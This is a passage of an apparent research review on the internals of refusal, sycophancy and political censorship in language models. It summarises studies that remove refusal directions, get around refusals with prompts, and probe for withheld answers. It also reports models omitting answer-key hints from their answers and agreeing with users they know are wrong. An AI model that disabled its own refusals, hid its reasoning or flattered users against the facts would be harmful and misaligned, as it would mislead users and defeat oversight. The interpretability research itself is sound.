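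In open models, the first token nearly always indicates whether the model will refuse. *SDialog* (2025), a paper about a software toolkit, reports that Llama-3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the most likely first token is "Here", averaging only 0.26. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two models about biological, chemical and computer hazards. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5 per cent of refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7 per cent of other replies. Using a tuned lens, they found that the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 of 32, and rose further for questions the model usually refused. In Qwen3-8B, the rise began at about layer 16.

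The logit lens shows refusal words only in later layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) followed 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". At the position where the model wrote "sorry", that word never ranked first before block 22, but it did in all 17 refusals by block 23. The banned words in Rana's study also became visible at about layer 22 in a Qwen model of this size, so the timing may reflect where the logit lens starts to work in this model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* also states that it does not locate the decision to refuse.

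Both lens studies tracked only refusal words, so neither can rule out that a compliant opening such as "Here" was briefly the most likely output before a refusal became more likely. The tuned lens could also have hidden such an opening, because it tends to show the final output at early layers.

### A default that known names switch off

Models also refuse when they lack an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say in one word what sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name. It apologised and said it could find no record of him. Features related to sports pushed it toward naming a sport, but a parallel pathway toward "I apologize" had a stronger effect.

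That second pathway depends on "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

To test this, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport or, in one case, chess. Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of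 the mechanism.

Here the refusal comes first, as the default, and evidence of a known answer removes it. The competition implied by the word "outvoted" was between the apology and a push toward sports in general, not a particular sport. The random answers support this reading. They also show that when researchers switch off a refusal and get an answer, the model may not have formed that answer beforehand.

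### One direction, then several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared the average activations of open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gave a direction in the residual stream. Removing activity along that direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes these results as evidence that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

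The experiment showed that a simple internal signal helps cause refusals, but not how. The signal might cancel an answer the model has already begun to form, so that removing it releases that answer. Or it might turn the model toward an apology, so that removing it leaves the model to compose an answer from the beginning. Both possibilities predict the same result, because the researchers removed the signal throughout the network and the model never entered the refusing state.

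Later work found more than one such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimising their effect on refusals instead of averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones, which are sets of directions where each direction, and any mixture of them with positive weights, controls refusal. They also found directions that control refusal independently of one another. Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. The refusal features in Claude also fall into several loose groups, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

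*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) disabled a selected set of connections in a model, which lowered the average log-odds of refusal on 64 harmful prompts from 4.9 to −9.7. The study then restored only one number at each prompt token, the amount of activity along the refusal direction at layer 15. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94 per cent of the loss. This suggests that much of what the later layers need to produce a refusal is available at the prompt tokens by layer 15, before the model has written anything. However, the study had selected the connections for their effect on that same number, which makes the recovery less surprising.

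### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so the average difference between harmful and harmless requests could reflect either a judgement about the request or a plan to refuse it. In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* by using cases where the model made a mistake. They read the stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few fixed formatting tokens.

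At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it went on to accept resembled those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those of other accepted requests. Representations of harmless requests that the model refused first resembled those of other harmless requests, then those of other refused requests. The representations therefore seem to reflect the request at the end of the instruction and the coming response at the end of the prompt.

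The researchers also derived a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. To test what each direction does, they added a question to the request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so this direction seems to promote negative words regardless of whether the model judges the request harmful.

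Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked the separation in 15 open models. One of their tests uses only requests that one of two models refused and the other answered. For models A and B, they calculated

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

where π(A) is the probability that a reading from model A is higher for a request that A refused than for one that A answered, and π(B) is the same for B. If the reading depends only on the request, then the better it predicts A's refusals, the worse it predicts B's, and Π is zero. If it follows each model's own decision, Π is positive. As a benchmark, the probability that a model would begin with a refusal word gave values of 0.45 to 0.49.

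The readings at the end of the instruction were largely the same across models, while those at the end of the prompt varied with each model's decision. But the earlier reading may be a fairly shallow judgement. A simple classifier using only the words and word pairs in the request ranked harmfulness better than Zhao and colleagues' original monitor in every model tested. If the wording is enough to produce this signal, the model does not need to form an answer first.

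Refusal also depends on different things in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that it depended on a judgement of harm in two of four models. A third responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. When the study repeated the added-question test, the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, so the direction captures only part of the judgement.

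*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the signal separating harmful from harmless requests was weak and peaked at layer 9. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to that signal and grew about sixfold between layers 11 and 18. Part of that growth may be unrelated to refusal, since residual stream vectors often get longer in later layers.

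A probe that predicts refusals from signals close to the reply may be detecting a stock phrase that is about to appear rather than a decision to withhold anything. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to recognise coming refusals in Qwen3-1.7B and then checked which tokens the probe's direction favoured. Nearly all the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe had learned to detect that opening.

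### Decoding the answers that models refuse to give

A model that refuses a question may still have the information to answer it. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this with questions that chat models tend to refuse and that call for a number, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The questions were about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names, and many have no reliable true answer. The researchers wanted to predict what the model would say, whether or not it was right.

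They first obtained numbers from three open chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi-6B, with prompts that got around the refusals. Then they gave each model a harmless sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, occupation or person. They recorded the stream at the last token and fitted a linear regression:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

Here A contains the recorded activations, y contains the model's numbers, and λ limits the size of the weights w, so the probe is less likely to memorise its training data.

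On examples held out from training, the predictions for a country's average IQ correlated above 0.8 with the numbers the models gave. For occupations, Gemma 2 9B reached about 0.7 on most questions and more than 0.9 on some. The two smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. Correlations for political figures and invented names were much weaker. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each question.

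The researchers also trained probes on the base models, which answer such questions without refusing, and applied them to the chat versions. These probes did about as well as ones trained on the chat models on many questions, especially those about countries, but much worse on others. Post-training evidently preserves some of the associations behind these answers in roughly the same form.

This is good evidence about what the models store, but it doesn't show that they form an answer and then withhold it. The harmless sentence was a sensible control because it kept the question's wording from giving the answer away. But it meant that nobody had asked the models about IQ, so they had nothing to refuse when the researchers recorded their activations.

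The probe also may not be finding a stored number. A country's name activates information about its wealth, region and schools, and a regression could combine these into a good estimate of what the model would say about IQ. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of the variation unexplained. It would help to know how well similar probes predict numbers that no model refuses to give, such as a country's rainfall, and numbers shuffled among the countries.

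Shrivastava and Holtzman give further evidence that the models use this information. They asked the chat models to compare thousands of pairs, such as which of two countries has more income inequality, and turned the choices into a ranking. For two of the occupation questions, Gemma 2 9B's ranking correlated with the probe's predictions at more than 0.7. But these comparisons also required prompts that got around refusals. The results suggest that the same associations affect several kinds of answer once a model is answering, but they provide little evidence about what happens when it refuses.

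Epifantsev and colleagues tested stored knowledge more directly, with questions that have correct answers. They gave the models each hazard question in two forms, with four answer options and without. When given options, the models almost always picked one, and they were right about as often on questions they usually refused in the open form as on questions they never refused.

The researchers found no significant relationship between whether a model refused a question and whether it had the correct answer to form. This is some evidence against editing, because if a model refused after detecting a dangerous answer forming, one might expect more refusals where it had the correct answer. But an internal checker might flag a wrong answer just as readily, and a model can pick the right option by luck. Still, refusal seems to depend more on the question than on whether the model can answer it.

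### Right answers that a model withholds

Multiple-choice questions also let researchers know exactly which token the model is withholding. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. The model still picked a letter rather than openly refusing.

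The harmful context did not seem to change which option the model took to be true, since a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases. The researchers also ruled out a clear case of editing, in which the model selects the right letter and a late layer then reverses the choice. If that were happening, the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward should still attend to it, but under harm pressure they often attended to the wrong option.

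The interference happens in the attention heads. A head's attention to an earlier position depends on how well the query, computed where the answer begins, matches the key, computed at the earlier position. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer matches a key feature for correct answers. Under harm pressure, the query also contains a "refuse and redirect" feature, which has a strongly negative match with harm-detection features in the keys. The two effects add together, so the correct option often gets less attention than the wrong one. Weakening the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

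This is competition over where to attend, and its result is close to diversion, because the correct letter often never reaches the position where the model would write it. The overall accuracy of 48.1 per cent is consistent with this, since it is about what guessing between two options would give, whereas reliably reversing the right answer would push accuracy toward zero. Anthropic presents the note as preliminary, and the explanation is incomplete. For example, weakening harm detection on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer.

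Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, offer better evidence that an answer can form despite a refusal. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ordinary questions with two options, A and B, and told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write "REFUSE". The model never gave the answer, but a linear probe could identify the correct option perfectly from the residual stream at the token where the refusal would begin.

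They next patched the stream at that single position with the stream from a run in which the model was free to answer. At layers 22 and 26, this made the model give the correct answer every time. The reverse patch never produced a refusal at one position, but at three positions in layer 16 it produced refusals in 84 per cent of cases. When they instead told the model to give the wrong option, patching one position worked in both directions.

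The patched state already contained the letter, so the patch does not show that the refusing run had an answer ready. The probe is more informative, but it shows only that the letter was present, not that it ever ranked above "REFUSE". The letter may have been present because the instruction to withhold the answer came after the question and the options. A harmful request is usually recognizable from the question itself, so the model can start refusing earlier.

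Liu and colleagues found a similar imbalance with harmful prompts written in ordinary language, but they describe this evidence as weaker. The examples had to pass a strict filter, and many were requests for speeches. The researchers left out requests for emails and articles because the model did not refuse them consistently.

### Looking for an answer behind the refusal

If a model forms a harmful answer and then suppresses it, weakening the refusal should make the model give that answer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) weakened parts of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B and found that the model often replaced its formal refusal with another kind of avoidance, either remarking that the request was dangerous or discussing legality and risk. The features involved also changed with depth, from step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9 to apologies and safety warnings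 at layer 31. This looks more like a model choosing among responses than one suppressing a finished answer. But if there are several refusal mechanisms, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, another one may have stayed active and suppressed the answer.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to respond to a special marker in the prompt, then measured the logits of refusal words and words for the hazardous subject. In one version, adding the marker lowered the logit of "Cannot" by 4.2 at layer 45 of 48, but the logit of "virus" hardly changed and that of "bacteria" fell by 2.7. If the refusal had been suppressing the subject words, their logits should have risen. They did rise in a version whose pretraining also included the marker, by 2.5 for "virus". The logits of refusal words and subject words can therefore change separately, at least in a model with this unusual training.

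Diversion explains these results better than editing does. The signals that lead to a refusal come from the request and are present before the reply begins, and the apology starts to form in the middle layers. Competition is probably involved too, since "I" must outscore other openings, and the pathways in the Batkin example clearly opposed each other. Topic words may also be active, but the mention account explains this when the request has named the subject. None of these studies shows a harmful continuation scoring highest before the refusal overtakes it, which is the first thing editing requires.

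Researchers could use a harmless substitute to test whether a model forms an answer before refusing. They could train a model to refuse questions about, say, the capitals of European countries, and keep a copy from before that training to confirm that it answered "Paris" when asked about France. If they asked for a one-word reply, "Paris" and "I", the first word of a refusal, would be candidates for the same position. The logit lens could then show, for each run, whether "Paris" ever ranks first there in an earlier layer before "I" overtakes it.

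Researchers could next run the usual test for editing by weakening "Paris" at that position in the middle layers, leaving the stream at the question's own tokens unchanged, and checking whether the refusal weakens too. They could also ask for the capital of an invented European country, for which the model has no answer to form. If the model refused as strongly as it did for France, that would be evidence against editing, unless the refusal came from its default response to unknown names.

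### Withholding what the reasoning contains

Reasoning models need a different test because they write out their thinking before they answer, so their first token is rarely the start of the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens to a reasoning model as it began to respond to harmful requests. In layers 30 to 32, words such as "Okay" and "Alright" dominated and typical refusal words ranked low, whether or not the model eventually refused. Such a model begins its reasoning with "Okay", so a researcher who mistook the word for the start of a harmful answer would wrongly conclude that every refusal that followed had replaced one.

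A model's reasoning can contain a complete answer that its final reply omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning and final answers of open-weight models that had received hints about the answers to test questions. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B received a hint that came from unauthorised access to an answer key. It discussed the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. The study reports a suppression rate of 93 per cent for that model. In another example, Step-3.5-Flash identified option B as medically correct in its reasoning but answered D because the supplied key listed D.

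In the second example, the model had certainly formed the answer it didn't give, since it had written it down. But the study concerns hints and answer keys, not harmful requests. A comparable figure for refusals would be the share in which the reasoning already contains the forbidden instructions, and not just a restatement of the request or a discussion of whether to comply. Even when the instructions are there, the model may leave them out of its final reply because it has recognised the request as harmful, which is also why a model refuses without reasoning. To test this, researchers could delete the instructions from the reasoning, keep everything else, and see whether the model still refuses.

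## When a model gives a substitute answer, what became of the original?

A user can tell that a refusal withholds something, but a substitute answer is harder to notice. The model may write a mild word where a vulgar one would fit, agree with a user who is wrong, or repeat a government's position on a historical event. These cases are useful to researchers because, unlike in refusals, the original and the substitute are often candidates for the same token position, so researchers can use a lens to track both through the layers.

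The original answer could have been displaced, been bypassed, or never formed. It was displaced if it led at the answer position and then lost its lead to the substitute. It was bypassed if it was active somewhere in the network but never led at that position. It never formed if it was not active at all in that run, even though the weights may store it. Editing requires displacement, but competition can also produce displacement. The other two outcomes fit diversion better.

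### English on the way to Norwegian

One word can also displace another when nobody is trying to suppress the first. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used the logit lens to track the probabilities of a Chinese word and its English counterpart across the layers of Llama-2 models that had to produce the Chinese word. The English word was more probable in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only towards the end. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found a similar sequence in other languages, mainly for words that carry much of a sentence's meaning.

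*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that when the target language was Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, the combined probability of a set of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target language was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic script stayed at or below 0.10 through layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The study attributes the rise of English words in the middle layers to a default toward English and other widely used languages in Latin script.

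The English curve rises and falls much like Rana's curve for banned words, although the closest thing to a ban on English was the request for Norwegian. So a similar curve for a censored answer is weak evidence of censorship.

Researchers could distinguish the two cases by removing an English word's vector from the middle layers. If the model was using that word as a step toward its Norwegian translation, the translation should become less likely. If the English word was only a competitor that later layers had to suppress, the translation should stay as likely or become more likely.

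### Toxic words after preference training

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common method of preference alignment, the stage of training that uses chosen and rejected responses. It minimises

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how much a given change from p₀ to p affects the loss. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

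Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 after DPO had made its output less toxic. A feed-forward neuron's key vector k determines how active it is, and its value vector v is what it adds to the stream:

contribution = g(k · x) v

where x is the neuron's input and g is a fixed function that is close to zero for negative inputs. Some value vectors promote toxic words. DPO hardly changed them, or anything else. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic value vectors could still elicit toxic words if something activated their neurons.

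Lee and colleagues proposed that many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the stream and made these neurons less active. Small changes can add up. For example, if x has 1,024 numbers and every entry of k is 0.1, training that lowers each number in x by 0.01 reduces the neuron's input by about 1, enough to silence a neuron whose input was 1.

On this account, training left the tendency to write toxic words in the weights but stopped ordinary prompts from triggering it. Toxic words get less support from the start, so later layers have less to remove, and training added no separate process to catch them.

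*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that bypassing toxic neurons explains only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. Setting the toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity levels produced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the full reduction, depending on the model. At least three-quarters of the effect must therefore come from other changes, which could include weaker support for toxic words, stronger support for competing words, or direct suppression of the toxic ones. Neither study isolates a component that responds to a toxic candidate, as editing would require.

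### Correct answers and agreeable ones

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users even though they are wrong. Experiments typically test this by adding a wrong opinion to a multiple-choice question, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way in *When Truth Is Overridden*, and on average the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time. In these experiments the prompt supplies the substitute answer, whereas Llama-2 usually gave its own second choice when a prompt forbade the right answer.

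They then used the logit lens to follow the four answer letters through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At each layer they rescaled the letters' logits so that the lowest scored 0 and the highest 1:

score(x) = (z(x) − z(min)) / (z(max) − z(min))

When the user gave no opinion, the correct letter pulled ahead from about layer 16. When the user gave one, the user's letter pulled ahead instead and was dominant by about layer 19, and the correct letter never gained a strong lead. So there was hardly a true answer at this position to override, despite the paper's title.

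Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, explain how this can happen. One layer at a time, they replaced the stream at the answer position in a run with the opinion with the stream from a run without it. In the same Llama model, this began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12, although no letter stood out in the logit lens until layer 17. Something about the opinion must therefore reach the answer position several layers before any answer does. As a control, they changed the correct letter by swapping the letters of two options, with no opinion stated. Replacing the stream then had almost no effect before layer 17.

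A small set of attention heads carries the user's opinion in Llama, and a broader set carries it in the two other models tested. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Later heads fetch an answer from the options, and when the user has given an opinion, they fetch the answer the user favors. This bypasses the correct answer, as diversion predicts. The mention account does not fully explain this, because mostly the same early heads were active when the user described an option without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element.

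In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave the same Llama model arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. It switched to that answer on 76 per cent of the questions that it otherwise answered correctly with high confidence. Replacing the residual stream at the answer position, at layer 18 or any later layer, with the one from a run without those arguments restored 96 per cent of the probability that the correct answer had lost.

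More than a dozen layers remained after layer 18, and all of them could still attend to the other models' arguments. In Rana's experiment on banned words, two remaining layers were enough to restore most of the suppression. Here the remaining layers barely changed the correct answer, which is strong evidence against a late process that detects disagreement and removes it.

Post-training can't be the sole cause either. Base models gave in at least as often as their post-trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

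### A correct answer that leads and then loses

The best evidence of displacement comes from Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They added hints to medical exam questions, each attributing a wrong answer to someone with a certain level of training. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. A first-year medical student had far less influence. The physician's answer took a lasting lead at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

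In Llama, layer 17 is also where Chen and colleagues first saw any answer stand out, so the correct answer may not have been ahead before then. In Gemma, the correct letter's probability collapsed as the hinted letter's rose. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to read the correct letter in runs without hints. On hinted questions that Gemma went on to get wrong, the probes identified the correct letter more than 90 per cent of the time before the switch and about 5 per cent of the time after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

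They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer. But accuracy so far below chance means the probes consistently chose another letter, presumably the hinted one. If the correct letter has a score of 3 and the hinted letter rises to 5, a probe will choose the hinted letter even if the signal for the correct one is as strong as before. The correct answer no longer scored highest in Gemma, but the model may still have represented it.

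For each question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the model's state without a hint, h, from its state with one, h′, and added the difference to the unhinted run. This switched 63 to 82 per cent of answers to the hinted letter. But h + (h′ − h) is h′, so they had replaced the whole unhinted state, including any answer it already contained. The result therefore doesn't show what displaced the original answer.

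Word order may explain why displacement appears with the medical hints but not in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their prompts stated the opinion before the question, while the medical hints came after the question and its options, when the network may already have identified the correct one. The results also differ on expertise. Users' descriptions of their own expertise made almost no difference in the Wang experiment, but the medical hints had a larger effect when they came from a more authoritative source. That graded effect fits competition, since a more authoritative source would give the suggested answer more weight. The usual test for editing would be to weaken the correct answer before layer 28.

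### "Are you sure?"

Chen and colleagues also tested a user who expressed doubt without proposing an answer. After the models had answered correctly, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user named an answer, compared with eight of ten for the other variations they tried.

Probes could read the model's original, correct answer from several of the new heads, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. This is plausible, because replacing the heads' output with what they produced before the doubt was raised helped to restore the answer. However, a head that promotes an answer would also carry information about it. Measuring whether these heads lower the answer's logit would be a more direct test.

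Of the sycophancy results, this one is closest to a speaker withdrawing a word, but the model had already written the answer one turn earlier. These heads could therefore work like the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2, which make words that have already appeared less likely.

### Detecting an error without forming the correction

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that sycophantic models detect the user's error. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that responded most to false statements also responded most to wrong opinions from users. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging facts stayed about the same (69 and 70 per cent). These heads evidently help the model avoid agreeing with users who are wrong.

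A model could represent a claim such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false without forming the true answer, "Canberra", as a candidate. Pandey also reports signs of a late override in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, where the logit-lens gap between trials in which the model agreed with the user and trials in which it disagreed peaked before the last layer and then shrank. Llama-3.1-70B had no earlier peak. But the gap compares different trials, so it doesn't show that the correct answer ever led in those where the model agreed with the user. If the correct answer had led in those trials until the late layers, the two kinds of trial should have looked alike in the middle layers and separated afterwards.

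As with toxic words in GPT-2, training can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of the underlying mechanism in place. Meta's updated post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama cut sycophancy from 39 to 3.5 per cent. Of the 72 most important attention heads for each task, the tasks had 57 in common before the update and 51 after it.

Models also let errors pass when the user has expressed no opinion and only wants a task done. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, collected 300 false premises. In one example, a request for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize acceptance speech assumes that he won for relativity, when he won for his work on the photoelectric effect. GPT-5.1 corrected 96 per cent of the premises when they were presented alone, but 10 per cent when they were part of a task, such as work on a thesis. Of the premises they had corrected alone,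 models let between 19 per cent (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90 per cent (GPT-5.1) pass in a task. This is partly because the task prompts included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments.

The researchers then compared 134 pairs of prompts in which Qwen3.5-9B corrected a false premise when it was presented alone but not when it was part of a task. At the false words, the model's internal states were nearly identical in the two conditions, and the words were about equally unexpected to the model. The researchers take this as evidence that the model registers the error both times. But an unfamiliar true statement can be just as unexpected, so the comparison needs true premises as a control.

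When the false claim was part of a task, the model's attention to it from the position where the reply begins was about 0.6 times as high in early layers, and 2 to 2.3 times as high in late layers, as when it was not. A longer prompt spreads attention more thinly, which might explain the decrease in early layers but not the increase in late ones. By those late layers, the states that led to a correction had already separated from those that led to compliance. When the researchers added the average difference between these states at a middle layer, corrections rose from 0 to 58 per cent, but accuracy on a reasoning benchmark fell from 78 to 61 per cent.

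Diversion best describes this case. In the middle layers, the model shifts toward doing the task, and there is no sign that it had started to form a correction earlier.

### Official answers to political questions

Many open models from Chinese developers give evasive or false answers about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested nine open models, eight of them Chinese. When asked in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B answered with propaganda framing 94 per cent of the time, while GLM-4-9B, from another Chinese developer, was accurate 88 per cent of the time. Newer models may substitute more and refuse less. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 such questions. Two later Qwen3.5 models refused none, but an AI judge gave their answers the highest possible score for official framing.

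Probes perfectly separated political questions from matched controls in all nine models. This means little, because probes also separated food questions from technology questions, and even separated questions into groups when the labels had been randomly shuffled. Frank therefore trained probes on some political topics and tested them on others. In the eight models tested this way, accuracy at the best layer was between 94 and 100 per cent.

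The models represent the topic as sensitive, but this doesn't mean they represent the true answer. Yi-1.5-9B also detected sensitive topics but almost never refused to discuss them. GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, but refused some of them in Chinese. Its weights store the facts, but those facts may or may not be active when it processes a question in Chinese.

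If censorship covers a true answer that has already formed, disabling it should let that answer out. Frank tried to disable it by changing the stream along the direction v that distinguishes political questions:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

In three models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. In Qwen3-8B, just 1 per cent of 96 answers were accurate, and 39 per cent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of the topic together with the signal for censorship. Another possible explanation is that the intervention was too strong. Setting α to 1 removes the direction exactly, but the values used on Qwen3-8B ran from 2 to 20. At 8, the signal along v becomes seven times its original size and points the opposite way, which could distort the model's representation of the question. A finished true answer did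 not emerge in either case.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides better evidence of competition. It uses 90 questions chosen because Qwen3-32B tended to answer them falsely but sometimes answered truthfully. Repeated runs of the same prompt differ only in their random draws, so where a true answer and a false one diverge, both continuations must have had a reasonable chance. The true answer was therefore a candidate in some runs, although the first word that differs may be harmless and only later lead to a true or false claim. The models could also classify their own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could. This shows that they can use the facts when judging a finished answer, but not that the facts were active while they wrote it.

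A reasoning model's original answer may survive in its written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. In 11.1 per cent of valid responses, the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. If the reasoning also included the relevant facts, the model had formed the original answer and then left it out. But the keywords may only have restated the question, which wouldn't show that the model had formed an answer. Counting specific facts that appear in the reasoning but in neither the prompt nor the final answer would distinguish these cases.

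## Does a model detect its own unwanted output?

A reasoning model that writes down a fact and then leaves it out of its answer has edited the answer only if it checked the fact and rejected it. It may simply have gone on to write something else. For a model to edit its output, some part of the network must respond to an unwanted word or answer as unwanted, and that response must change what the model writes. Some people with aphasia can tell that they have said the wrong word but can't replace it, and a language model might likewise detect an error without correcting it.

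### "Damn"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude was told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-lens anyway. In the Golden Gate example, the lens also showed general words such as "thinking" and "thoughts" in the base model, and "damn" in the post-trained model. The table gives the share of trials, across 40 concepts, in which such words reached the lens's top five at any copied token.

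| Instruction and word | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't think about X": a word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| "Don't think about X": "damn" | 30% | 82% |
| "Think about X": either of these | 0% | 0% |

The researchers tentatively read this as a trace of metacognition, in which the post-trained model represents an assessment of its own thinking. But they warn that they have not shown that the failure causes these words, which the instruction alone might produce. The experiment could hardly have settled this, because the concept appeared in almost every trial, leaving few successes to compare with the failures. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the outside reviewers, had asked for evidence of error detection. They describe the words as emerging after the model fails to comply, and so assume a causal link that the study did not establish.

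"Damn" could also simply come from a familiar script. In stories and jokes, a person told not to think of something usually thinks of it and may well swear, and the J-lens picks up words that a model may write later. The base model's 30 per cent fits this explanation, since its training text would include that script. Post-training could then strengthen the effect because the instruction now applies to the character whose lines the model writes. Researchers could test this by removing the vector for the bridge while the model copies the sentence and leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" and "fail" disappear too, they were probably a reaction to the thought, but if they remain, they came from the instruction.

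Even a clear result would not show that the models catch a word before saying it. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, and there is no sign that "bridge" was about to interrupt it. The theories of speech monitoring all concern what a speaker is preparing to say. A signal that responds to an unwanted thought would be closer to the mental search that Wegner proposed to explain why people who try not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one.

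Lindsey tested more directly whether models can detect an internal state that has not affected their text. Lindsey told the models that someone might have injected a thought, and in some trials added a concept's vector to the residual stream. With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The standard Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Base models often made false reports, and none had a higher rate of correct reports than of false ones, so post-training seems important here too.

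*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but asks whether they represent a fact about their own state or only react to something irregular and report it. The paper also describes a related criticism by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models notice an anomaly but can't reliably identify the concept and often guess a common word. These objections matter a great deal for claims about introspection but less for editing, because the monitor in the conflict theory of speech is also sensitive only to an irregularity. For editing to occur, the signal must alter the output.

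### "BUT"

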